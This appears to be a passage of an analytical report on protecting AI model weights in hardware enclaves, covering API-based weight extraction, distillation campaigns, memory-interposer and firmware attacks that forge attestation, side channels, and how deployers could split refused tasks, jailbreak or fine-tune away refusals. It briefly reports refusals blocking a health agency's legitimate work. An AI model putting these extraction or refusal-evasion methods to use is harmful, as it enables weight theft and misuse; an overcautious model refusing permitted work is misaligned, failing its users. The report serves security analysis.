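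Enclaves don't guarantee that the model will be available when someone needs it, because the host operator controls the electricity, network and disks. Gu and colleagues write that attackers who control the host can launch denial-of-service attacks "at will". NVIDIA likewise says that an operator can refuse to start a workload or can terminate it.

Stopping the enclave doesn't expose the weights, so an interruption is mainly the deployer's concern. A company that runs the model on its own premises would only be shutting down its own service. In a third-party cloud, the deployer needs a contract with the provider, because the hardware can't prevent the provider from turning off a server. The laboratory can also interrupt the service by withholding the key at the next restart.

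### What the answers reveal

The confidentiality guarantee does not cover what P sends out. Every answer depends on the weights, so someone who collects enough answers can learn something about them even if the enclave works perfectly.

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) showed that querying a model could yield actual weights. The attack targeted OpenAI's models through the company's API, which paying customers use to send prompts from their own software. The analysis assumes that the API reveals nothing beyond its answers, not even through timing. A perfect enclave would allow the same kind of access, so the results apply to any enclave whose program offers the same options.

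The attack targets the last layer of the model. For each prompt, the earlier layers produce a list of h numbers, where h is the hidden dimension. The last layer multiplies this list by a matrix, M, to give each token in the vocabulary a score, or logit, which determines how likely the model is to choose that token. The vocabulary is much larger than h. For example, the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA has a hidden dimension of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

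The model's scores reveal h because h is smaller than the vocabulary. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, each prompt would produce five scores that depend on just two numbers. The scores for any third prompt would then be a weighted sum of the scores for the first two. In general, new prompts stop adding independent lists of scores after h prompts, so an attacker can find h by sending many random prompts and counting the independent lists. In a test on Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a hidden dimension of 2,048, this method gave 2,047.

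From the same lists, the attacker can recover the product of M and an unknown h-by-h matrix, G. The attacker can't separate the two, because different combinations of earlier layers and final matrix produce the same scores.

No commercial API gave out the full list of scores, but OpenAI's gave the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to any token's score. The researchers added a large bias to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside a reference token. They then subtracted the bias to find how each of the four scores differed from the reference token's score. This basic method takes about 25,000 queries to recover a full list for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A refinement collects several lists at once.

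The researchers found hidden dimensions of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage, two small models that OpenAI has since retired. Extracting the final matrices cost about $4 and $12. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they found only the hidden dimension, for $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the full matrix would cost $2,000 and $8,000. OpenAI confirmed the dimensions and asked the researchers not to publish those of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

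In the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, the final matrix has about 262 million entries, only 0.4% of the model's parameters. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to recover the layer before it, because the earlier calculations aren't simple multiplications.

The researchers notified the affected providers in December 2023, and Google and OpenAI had changed their APIs by early March 2024. According to the researchers' web post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), both providers restricted queries that combine a bias with log probabilities, which made the attack considerably more expensive but not impossible. Providers that had never let customers set a bias, such as Anthropic, were not vulnerable.

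A laboratory that ships a model in an enclave must make the same choices when it writes P. This attack fails if P returns only text and accepts no bias. If P offers both options, the company can run the attack on its own machine, where the laboratory can't see the queries and the company pays nothing per token. An audit of P should therefore cover what P returns by design as well as accidental leaks.

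### Copying the weights and imitating the model

An attacker may be able to imitate a model without obtaining any of its weights. In distillation, a developer sends prompts to a strong model and trains another model on the answers. The new model learns to respond similarly, though its weights may have nothing in common with the original's. Many laboratories distill their own models to make cheaper versions.

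Carlini and colleagues distinguish two aims of model stealing. Accuracy means that the stolen model performs as well as the original on some task, and fidelity means that it gives about the same output for every valid input. A copy of w has both from the start. Distillation usually aims for accuracy on the tasks that the prompts cover, and the result may differ greatly from the original on other tasks. The developer also has to supply a model to train, the computing power to train it and enough well-chosen prompts.

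Imitating small models with a narrow purpose was already cheap in 2024. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes imitations of two commercial embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that search software can find texts with a similar meaning. Collecting the outputs cost about $88 for OpenAI's model and $68 for one from the AI company Cohere, and the paper puts the total cost of the theft below $300.

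Distilling a large language model takes much more data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of doing this to its Claude models. All the figures are Anthropic's own:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
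| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic counts about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total, an average of roughly 670 exchanges each. Many of the prompts would look harmless on their own, but Anthropic says it recognised the campaigns because thousands of similar prompts arrived from coordinated accounts. It says it traced them to the companies through IP addresses and other technical data. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

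Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims and used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips, a policy it already supported. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026), published by CNN, reported them as allegations and noted that OpenAI had made similar ones in a memo to a US House committee. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges through 25,000 accounts between April and June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*.

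Others have since supported the general charge. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate hearing in April that there was "strong evidence" that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models (written testimony, Toner 2026). In September, three US security agencies named the four companies and two others in a joint advisory (reported in Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). These statements make it likely that large-scale distillation took place, but they don't confirm Anthropic's counts.

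Imitating a model seems to produce a worse one. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports a White House memorandum that says distilled models don't match the full capabilities of American ones but sell at a lower price. Their lower price can still hurt the model owner's business. The web post by Carlini and his co-authors recalls that most people thought distilling a model was no cheaper than training one, whereas Anthropic now says it takes a fraction of the time and cost.

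An enclave on the company's premises may make distillation harder to detect. Anthropic detected it from patterns in traffic through its own systems, but a laboratory whose model runs in the enclave may never see the company's prompts. The company also wouldn't need fake accounts. Hardware speed would be the main limit. At 1,000 tokens per second and 500 tokens per answer, a machine would take about three months to write 16 million answers. The confidentiality guarantee would still hold, because the weights themselves would stay secret.

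### Guaranteed, conditional and absent

The guarantees in the first three rows depend on the assumptions about hardware, keys and P.

| Property | Status | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The host can't read the weights in the enclave | Guaranteed | Apart from what outputs, timing and sizes reveal |
| The enclave started with the approved program | Guaranteed | The verifier must check attestation |
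| The host can't alter the program or loaded weights unnoticed | Guaranteed | Putting back old data is a separate problem |
| The weights are the ones the laboratory released | Conditional | P must check a tag, signature or hash, and reject keys from a fake key service |
| The weights are the latest version | Conditional | P or the key service must reject old versions |
| Memory contains the latest data written | Conditional | Depends on the product and on whether the attacker can tamper with the memory hardware |
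| The user receives the answer that P produced | Conditional | The encrypted connection must end inside the enclave |
| The encrypted file stays secret for years | Conditional | The cipher and the keys must remain secure |
| The weights contain no backdoor | Absent | Attestation covers the program, and signatures show only where the weights came from |
| The model's size stays secret | Absent | File size and timing give clues |
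| The model runs when someone needs it | Absent | The host operator can switch it off |
| Nobody can imitate the model | Absent | Its answers can serve as training data |
| The deployer asks only for acceptable things | Absent | The guarantees hold for every x |

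## How have these guarantees held up against attack?

Recent attacks have undermined two of the assumptions behind these guarantees, that the hardware is sound and that the vendor's keys have not been compromised. Since September 2025, researchers have extracted attestation keys from Intel processors, forged attestation on both Intel and AMD machines, and read the memory of running enclaves. Some of these attacks require a few minutes inside the server's case and others require only control of its software, and a company that runs the laboratory's model on its own premises has both kinds of access.

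### Attacks on the memory modules

Server memory comes on removable modules, so an attacker can insert a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a module and its slot. All data between the processor and that module then passes through the board. The processor encrypts the data, but the attacker can still record it or interfere with it. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, reports that earlier work put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. Four recent attacks cost far less. DDR4 and DDR5 in the table are successive generations of memory.

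| Attack | Equipment | Memory | Products | What the attacker gains | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | DDR4 | Intel SGX | Attestation keys | None |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Under $50 | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Enclave memory on SGX, false attestation on SEV-SNP | None for DDR4 machines |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Attestation keys on Intel, other secret keys on AMD | None |
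| DDRop (2026) | $159 | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | On TDX, enclave memory and forged attestation | Partial, on some Intel processors |

WireTap and TEE.fail observe encrypted data without altering it. They work because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way. If a program stores a number between 0 and 31, an attacker who has learned the 32 possible encrypted versions can recognise the number whenever it appears, without breaking the cipher. Intel says the researchers built a dictionary from ciphertext to plaintext for "low entropy data", which means data with few possible values. The intermediate values in a calculation with a secret key are a much better target for this than the weights. The cipher works on blocks of 16 bytes, and each block holds eight weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary.

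The test equipment maker Keysight (2025) puts the cost of WireTap at about $1,000. The researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University who developed the attack told The Hacker News (2025) that the extracted keys let any hacker "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware". In TEE.fail (Chuang et al.), the same group used second-hand equipment to extend the method to DDR5 and confidential virtual machines. They extracted a key from an Intel machine whose attestation status was fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a virtual machine on an AMD Zen 5 processor. Zen 5 hides a virtual machine's encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but this doesn't stop someone who taps the memory directly.

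TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025). The company's administrators already have that control. Estimates of the attack's duration range from three minutes in that post to 15 minutes in a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.

Battering RAM and DDRop change what the processor reads. Battering RAM makes two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach an enclave's data through an address that the processor doesn't protect. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, which KU Leuven says leaves no trace. Intel and AMD released software fixes after the same team's BadRAM attack in 2024, but Battering RAM gets past their checks because its circuit board behaves normally until the machine has started.

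DDR5 blocks that trick, so DDRop drops writes to memory instead. The processor then reads old data as if it were current, and it can't detect the error because memory encryption on these servers doesn't guarantee freshness. The $159 covers parts but not development or assembly, according to *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers have published the designs.

They demonstrated two attacks on TDX that matter for weights. In the first, they switched another customer's virtual machine into debug mode. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. Once one succeeded, the hypervisor could copy the machine's memory unencrypted and then restore the original data. The victim's attestation did not change. In the laboratory's case, that memory would contain the data key and, during loading, the weights. In the second, they started a virtual machine with software of their choice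 and overwrote its launch measurement with that of a legitimate program, and the processor signed the false measurement. On AMD, they interfered with protected virtual machines but did not report forging attestation.

Vendors can't fix the memory encryption with an update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode, the updatable code inside a processor, could not change it. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation for TEE.fail. Some recent Intel processors have an optional cryptographic integrity mode that helps against attacks like Battering RAM. It would also stop DDRop from tampering with other customers' virtual machines, but an attacker could still forge the measurement of their own virtual machine. The mode is not the default, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel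 TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

### What a forged attestation means for the weights

An administrator with an extracted attestation key can have the data key sent to an ordinary computer and decrypt the 140 GB file of weights already on the company's disks. The weights are then unprotected, even though the cipher, the loader and the key service all worked as designed.

The laboratory also checks the GPU, but this didn't help in TEE.fail. Chuang and colleagues ran GPU work outside any enclave and still passed NVIDIA's attestation by presenting the attestation of a GPU in a different computer as their own. More generally, Gu and colleagues explain that the confidential virtual machine has full privileges to configure the GPU, so an attacker who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

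An attacker could buy a server, extract its attestation key, and use the key against a laboratory whose machines they have never touched. They would also need the encrypted weights, the wrapped data key and a connection to the key service, and the key service would have to accept any genuine Intel processor. A hacker who has copied the encrypted files from a well-guarded data centre might have everything except the attestation key. Intel can revoke the attestation key once it learns of the theft, but the laboratory can't take back a data key that it has already released.

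### Attacks that need only software

Vendors do promise protection against a host operator who controls only the software, so they treat these flaws as bugs and fix them.

The most serious recent attack is Fabricked, which researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in April 2026. *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls the hypervisor and the UEFI, the firmware that starts the machine. AMD's own threat model treats both as untrusted. AMD builds its processors from several smaller chips joined by an internal network, and the UEFI sets some of the routes on it. Malicious settings misroute the security processor's writes while it prepares the table that controls access to each page of memory, but the processor still reports success.

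The Fabricked attack on AMD's Infinity Fabric lets a malicious hypervisor read and change a virtual machine's memory, switch on debug mode and forge attestation reports. It requires no equipment and, according to Tom's Hardware (*Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*), works every time.

The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in August 2025, and AMD has issued firmware updates. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* mentions "some Zen 5-based products", while Tom's Hardware reports updates for Zen 3 and Zen 4 as well, so it's unclear exactly which processors had the flaw. AMD rates the severity at 5.9 out of 10, counting harm to integrity but none to confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with an attack that reads protected memory.

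*RMPocalypse* describes an attack earlier than Fabricked that also corrupts this table during start-up, with the same results and the same success rate. In October 2025, AMD published a bulletin on a flaw that matches this description, and Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5 as affected. Another AMD bulletin, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*, covers a flaw that could let a hypervisor corrupt a value that programs inside the virtual machine use to track their working memory. AMD rates this flaw as low severity and has released a fix.

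This record doesn't show that Intel's processors are safer. Schlüter and colleagues wanted to study both companies' products but found it infeasible to analyze Intel's, because Intel doesn't document how it checks the equivalent settings.

### Old versions and edited policies

A firmware fix protects the weights only if the key service stops accepting the old firmware. The company decides when to install updates on its own premises, and if it wanted the weights, it would leave the flaw in place. The laboratory's policy therefore needs a minimum firmware version as well as a list of approved loaders. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack works the same way with a retired loader. Either attack requires only keeping an old file and exploiting a published bug.

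If the laboratory raises the minimum version, customers who haven't updated can't restart the model. It may want to give them a few weeks to update, but the flaw is public and still usable during that time. A strict policy also has limits, because the laboratory can't require a patch that doesn't exist yet. Eight months passed between the private report of Fabricked and its publication, and for at least part of that time there was no patched version.

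An intruder with the right administrator account can edit the policy whatever brand of processor the enclave uses, and no chip maker can fix this. The laboratory could move the key service out of the cloud account and also require two people to approve each policy change, so that an intruder can't make one with a single stolen password.

### Diverted connections

Attestation identifies the software and the kind of chip, but not necessarily the machine. This matters for attested TLS, which adds attestation to the protocol that secures ordinary web connections. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker could silently redirect a connection meant for a sound server to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of binding the attestation to the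 connection, and none prevented the redirection.

The attacker needs a compromised machine and a way to redirect the traffic. According to SC Media, the flaw has a high severity rating, and affected products include Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp and Edgeless Systems' Contrast. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is adding formal verification (mathematical proofs about a protocol) to its work on the subject.

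The temporary keys in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's key exchange stop an attacker who only relays a genuine report. The exchange would still fail if the connection led to a machine that runs the approved loader but has an interposer on its memory. The report's signature would be genuine and its measurement correct, but the attacker might be able to extract the matching private key. One such machine among the thousands of servers in a data centre could be enough for the attack to succeed.

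### What side channels reveal

An enclave hides the contents of memory, but a hypervisor can often tell which addresses a program uses and when. For a language model, the weak point is the tokenizer, the program that splits a prompt into tokens. It looks up pieces of text in tables at fixed addresses, so the sequence of addresses reveals the text. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called TDXRay that used this leak on Intel TDX to reconstruct prompts with over 90% similarity to the originals. The attack requires control of the host's software, but no equipment and no bug in the virtual machine.

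A technique called oblivious RAM hides the pattern by shuffling the tables, but simple versions slowed the tokenizer by a factor of 53 to 369. Lee and colleagues' version keeps several shuffled copies and reshuffles one while the others are in use. On a TDX machine with an H100, the first token of the answer arrived as quickly as with an unprotected tokenizer, for prompts of typical production length. The host can still see the prompt's length.

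Another channel is open to an ordinary customer on the same server. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who used one GPU and timed their own reads from the server's main memory. These reads slow down when a model on another GPU is busy. The timings correlated at 0.99 with the length of the model's answers. Where a model gives short refusals, the timings also revealed whether it had refused a request, with a balanced accuracy of up to 0.955 (guessing would score 0.5). The full attack worked on only about two thirds of newly started models, and a production serving system with bursty traffic leaked too little to exploit. A server operator can nearly eliminate the signal by giving customers separate memory controllers.

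Both attacks reveal information about users rather than the weights. They matter most in a third-party cloud, since a company that runs the model on its own premises already knows the prompts. At least one other attack, HyperTheft (2024), extracted model weights, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk. It used ciphertext side channels, in which an attacker infers data from changes in encrypted memory. AMD has a feature that counters this kind of leak by hiding encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't protect against an attacker with an interposer.

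### Are physical attacks out of scope?

Intel and AMD say they never promised protection against interposers. In its response to *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel treats interposer attacks as out of scope, and AMD cites a table in its SEV-SNP technical paper that excludes them. For WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel points to a 2021 document that describes its memory encryption as giving limited confidentiality and no integrity or replay protection against physical attackers. Intel therefore doesn't plan to register either attack as a vulnerability.

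The researchers reply that confidential computing is supposed to keep out the host operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues point out that DDRop needs only one short visit, after which the attack runs entirely in software. A technician or contractor could make the visit, someone could plant the board during delivery, or a government could compel access. Chuang and colleagues say that vendors design server enclaves for data centres where the operator provides physical security, while many customers use them precisely to avoid trusting the operator.

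The vendors are right about what they promised, at least in their technical documents. But the Confidential Computing Consortium's list of possible outsiders includes the infrastructure owner and anyone with physical access, so the chip makers' scope is narrower than the industry's own description. AMD also released firmware mitigations in December 2025 for the attack described in its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, even though the attack requires physical access and AMD places it outside its threat model. Vendors seem to fix physical attacks when new firmware is enough and decline when they would have to change the chip.

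Intel advises anyone who relies on attestation to understand how the machines involved are physically protected. This is close to telling laboratories that the product isn't meant to protect weights on a customer's premises.

### RAND's highest security levels

RAND ranks its five security levels by the attackers they should stop. SL3 should stop cybercrime groups and insiders, SL4 should stop standard operations by leading state-level attackers, and SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. At SL4 and SL5, the enclave has to generate and store the decryption key itself.

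That requirement closes one of the routes above. If no key service holds the key, an attacker can't use a forged attestation to get it from one. The attacker would have to forge the attestation earlier, when the laboratory first encrypts the weights for the enclave. But the key is still in the enclave's memory, where attacks of the kind shown in 2025 and 2026 might reach it. Chuang and colleagues attacked one blockchain network by taking a private key directly from the application's own enclave, without using Intel's attestation key.

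A state can bribe a technician or intercept a delivery, and it can easily afford an interposer. An enclave on a current Intel or AMD processor therefore can't provide SL4 or SL5 security by itself if such an attacker can reach the machine. It arguably falls short of SL3 too, because an insider with access to the server room can afford a $159 interposer. Enclaves can still be useful at these levels as one layer of security in a building that keeps such attackers away from the servers.

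### Which defences help?

Guards and locked rooms are the most obvious defence against physical attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that a random attacker can't walk into a Google data centre and attach an interposer, and that Amazon and Microsoft run comparable sites. It also says that physical security is the only barrier to TEE.fail, so a single insider may be enough to carry out the attack.

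A guarded site doesn't stop an attacker who brings a key extracted elsewhere, so the key service also has to check which machine is requesting access. Chuang and colleagues report that, since their disclosure, some operators have begun verifying that a machine is in a secure cloud, and others are compiling lists of individual processors in known locations. Intel describes a similar check, in which the owner of a group of machines shows which platform certificates it holds. With such a list, a key extracted from a second-hand server is useless, and a connection diverted to an unlisted machine should also fail.

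These checks work well for the laboratory's own data centre or a large cloud. On the company's premises, however, the company can open the listed machine, and a location check would only confirm that the machine is in the company's building. The laboratory could ask for sealed cabinets, cameras and surprise inspections, but it would be guarding a site it doesn't control.

Better memory encryption would be a more lasting solution. The replay protection in Intel's older SGX covered only 512 MB, and Intel dropped it on servers so that SGX could cover up to 1 TB. The laboratory's 140 GB of weights wouldn't fit in the older design, and Chuang and colleagues say combining that design's guarantees with the larger size needs further research.

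CloakLM, software by Jain and colleagues, protects the weights in the GPU's memory, where they are probably unencrypted. It loads the model's layers in random order, scatters the weights across memory and fills idle capacity on the PCIe link with meaningless traffic. A thief who copies the memory gets pieces of the weights in an unknown order.

In the main test, the researchers copied the memory of an NVIDIA L40S GPU and tried to reconstruct the model from it. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a Llama model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time with it. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, CloakLM reduced the share of address ranges stored in adjacent memory from 91% to 2%.

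They also tested an attack that reconstructs a model from PCIe traffic, though they emulated it in software rather than tapping a real link. The target was a small yes-or-no classifier. The stolen copy's accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. The extra traffic raised the time to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. It also slowed loading by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, or around two and a half minutes for the laboratory's model. The speed of answers didn't measurably change.

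These results are good for a defence with so little overhead, but they don't help against the host operator. CloakLM assumes a trusted operating system and hypervisor, because anyone who controls them can look up where each piece went. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". The attack in their main test was also fairly crude, since it tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known answer. A more sophisticated attacker might match the pieces by numerical patterns in the weights, which CloakLM doesn't alter. CloakLM may be worth using in a cloud where the laboratory trusts the host software but worries about other customers or someone tapping the hardware.

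### How much depends on who holds the hardware

The guarantee is strongest when the laboratory runs its own service. A hacker who takes over the hypervisor still has to find an unpatched flaw, and the laboratory can patch its machines as soon as a fix appears. It can also restrict key release to processors in its own buildings. The main remaining danger is an employee with access to both the server room and the host software, and the laboratory can make sure few people have both.

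In a third-party cloud, the laboratory has to rely on the provider's guards and the honesty of its technicians. A large provider has little to gain from stealing one customer's model and would lose a great deal if caught. The deployer never touches the hardware, so it can't use an interposer, and it doesn't control the hypervisor. A government could still compel the provider to cooperate, and the laboratory might not learn of it.

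A company that hosts the model on its own premises controls the hypervisor, the firmware and the room, and it can delay updates. It can also practise on a spare server and repeat an attack as often as it likes, with nobody from the laboratory present. TEE.fail and DDRop require only equipment that almost any business could obtain, although the work still takes skill. Confidential computing will keep out a curious administrator who isn't prepared to open the case. If the company has decided to take the weights, the laboratory has to rely mostly on its contract and the company's fear of being caught. That may be acceptable for a model that helps assess insurance claims, but not for one whose theft would endanger the public.

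## Why can the deployer still ask the model for anything?

Even if the processor is sound, the vendor's keys are safe and the deployer never sees the weights, the deployer can still use the model for purposes the laboratory would never have agreed to, because the hardware only checks which program runs.

The argument has four steps:

1. The enclave runs the measured program P on the weights w and an input x. It returns P(w, x) or fails visibly.
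2. This holds for every x. The hardware takes its launch measurement before the first prompt arrives, so neither the measurement nor the release of the key depends on x.
3. The deployer is entitled to supply x. In NVIDIA's design for customers' own data centres, the customer "controls which inputs are sent into the attested workload".
4. The enclave therefore processes a harmful request as faithfully as a harmless one.

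This conclusion applies only to the enclave. The model may still refuse the request if the laboratory trained it to, and P may contain a filter that blocks certain prompts. Those limits come from what the laboratory put into w and P, and attestation does not require them.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's threat model covers attackers who want to read the data or alter the code inside the enclave. It doesn't cover a customer who types a harmful prompt, because doing so requires neither.

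The integrity guarantee can even hinder the laboratory, because its staff can't change an answer or add a rule in a running enclave. If they learn of a new kind of misuse after an enclave has started, that enclave keeps using the rules it started with.

### What the company controls

In the running example, the company can't read or change the weights, and it can't replace the loader without failing attestation. The company controls nearly everything else about the service.

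The deployer writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each user's message. The deployer might instruct the model to compare each claim with the customer's policy and explain any doubts, or to find a reason to reject every claim above $10,000. The launch measurement is the same in both cases because the system prompt is part of the input x.

The company also supplies the claims letters and any background information, which the model usually can't verify. If the company writes in the system prompt that customers have agreed to a search of their medical history, the model can't independently check whether they did. The company can also split up a task that the model would refuse as a whole. It could ask in one session which letters suggest that the writer is in distress, and in another for the lowest settlement that a claimant in a hurry might accept.

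When a model uses tools, it only writes requests, such as a search query or a payment order, and other software carries them out. The company can write that software and run it outside the enclave, so the company decides whether the model searches the claims archive or the claimants' social media accounts, and whether a payment needs a human signature.

The hardware can't control how an answer is used after it leaves the enclave. An insurer could use an estimate of how likely a customer is to fall ill to decide whom a nurse should call, or to decide whose policy to cancel. The prompt and the answer might be identical in both cases, so even someone who read everything that passed through the enclave couldn't tell the two uses apart.

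### Does key release limit use?

Nobody can start the model without the laboratory's key, which gives the laboratory some control over its use. It can refuse the key to a company it distrusts, a machine outside an approved building or a loader with a known bug. In the version of NVIDIA's design for Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many machines, the model provider defines "who may run" its models. For a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, this may be the most useful restriction an enclave supports.

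The key service's check restricts which organisations and machines can run the model, but not what they use it for. An honest insurer and a dishonest one with the same equipment would send the key service equivalent evidence. The check also happens when the enclave starts, which could be months before anyone at the company thinks of a harmful use.

If a company breaks its contract, the laboratory can withhold the key at the next restart. But the laboratory must first learn of the breach, and the key exchange contains no information about prompts.

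### Does the enclave protect the model's refusals?

A better objection is that an enclave can prevent the deployer from removing the model's refusals. Laboratories train their models to decline some requests, and fine-tuning can undo this. If the enclave program P only runs the model, the deployer can't fine-tune it, and the refusals stay in the weights w.

This benefit is real but indirect, because the enclave protects the weights and the refusals happen to be part of them. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was in a similar position in 2025. The ordinary commercial version of Anthropic's Claude refused some of its prompts, and the agency couldn't retrain the model itself. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic worked with the government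 and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. The case also shows that refusals can block legitimate requests.

The protection fails if P allows fine-tuning. An insurer may well want to train the model on its own claims letters. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention fine-tuning on private data as another use for confidential computing, although their design doesn't cover it. If the insurer chooses the training examples, it can include some in which the model complies with requests it used to decline.

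The company may also find a jailbreak, which is wording that gets past the model's refusals. On its own premises, it can try thousands of versions without anyone at the laboratory noticing or closing its account. Often it won't need a jailbreak, because the laboratory can only train the model to decline requests that look harmful, and most of the ways the insurer could misuse the model look like routine office work. If the company obtains the weights through one of the hardware attacks, the enclave no longer protects anything.

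The laboratory might also remove the refusals itself if an important customer asks. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a contract document that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. In it, the US Department of Defense asks OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that it rejected this wording and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed version, but withdrew this confirmation a few hours later. The document is good evidence of what the Department wanted, but it is still unclear what OpenAI agreed to.

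### Sealed prompts also hide misuse

If the hardware can't limit what the company uses the model for, the laboratory can still set limits in the contract. To enforce them, it needs to know what the company does with the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat a sealed model and sealed user data as independent features, so a system can have either or both. A laboratory that hosts its own model and seals only the weights can still read the prompts, which is how Anthropic was able to look for distillation campaigns. If the laboratory also seals the prompts, it can no longer look for these campaigns this way.

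Cohere's *Security Model* describes a product in which the customer's computer encrypts each prompt so that only the enclave can decrypt it. The enclave generates the decryption key and never shares it. Neither the cloud provider nor Cohere, which operates the service, can read the prompts or the responses. Both can still observe metadata, such as each request's arrival time, size and target model, which Cohere lists as a remaining risk to its customers' privacy.

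Someone investigating misuse has almost no evidence except the metadata. It might show that a customer sends a million prompts of similar length every day, which could be a sign of distillation, but it wouldn't show that one of those prompts asks for help with a cyberattack.

There are good reasons to prevent the laboratory from reading prompts. A hospital or law firm may be unable to use an outside model otherwise, and a laboratory that can read prompts can also leak them or receive a court order to hand them over. But encryption that stops employees from snooping also stops investigators from reading prompts to look for abuse.

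When the model runs on the company's premises, the laboratory may be unable to see the prompts, even without special encryption, because they never leave the building. The contract could require the company to keep logs and show them to an auditor, but if the company runs the logging software, it can leave entries out.

A monitor inside the enclave could solve part of this problem, but only if someone other than the deployer receives its results. Claude Gov, the version of Claude for US national security agencies, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. According to the California district court, Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor can't intervene in what the model does.

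### Anthropic and "all lawful uses"

Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows that a contractual limit can achieve little when the model owner can't observe or stop the model's use. Anthropic had about as much control over its deployed model as the laboratory has in the running example, although the dispute isn't about enclaves.

The Department began using Claude Gov in March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. By January 2026, the usage policy permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The court calls the policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. Anthropic couldn't view the Department's prompts, or alter or shut down a deployed model.

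Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed with a federal appeals court, says the company could influence how the model worked only before deployment. Anthropic had an incentive to argue this, since the Department had accused it of being able to disable Claude during a war. But the California court found that the government had not rebutted the evidence. The government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a summary of the appeal by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

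In autumn 2025, the Department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance.

The Department holds that the law and the military chain of command determine how the armed forces operate, and that no supplier should have a veto. It also objects on practical grounds, since an officer in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for a supplier's permission. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic had wanted the Department to call in real time for permission to make an exception.

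Anthropic said that Claude wasn't reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. This second point is central to the disagreement because a new use that the law doesn't address is probably lawful, and a contract for all lawful uses leaves the decision to the deployer.

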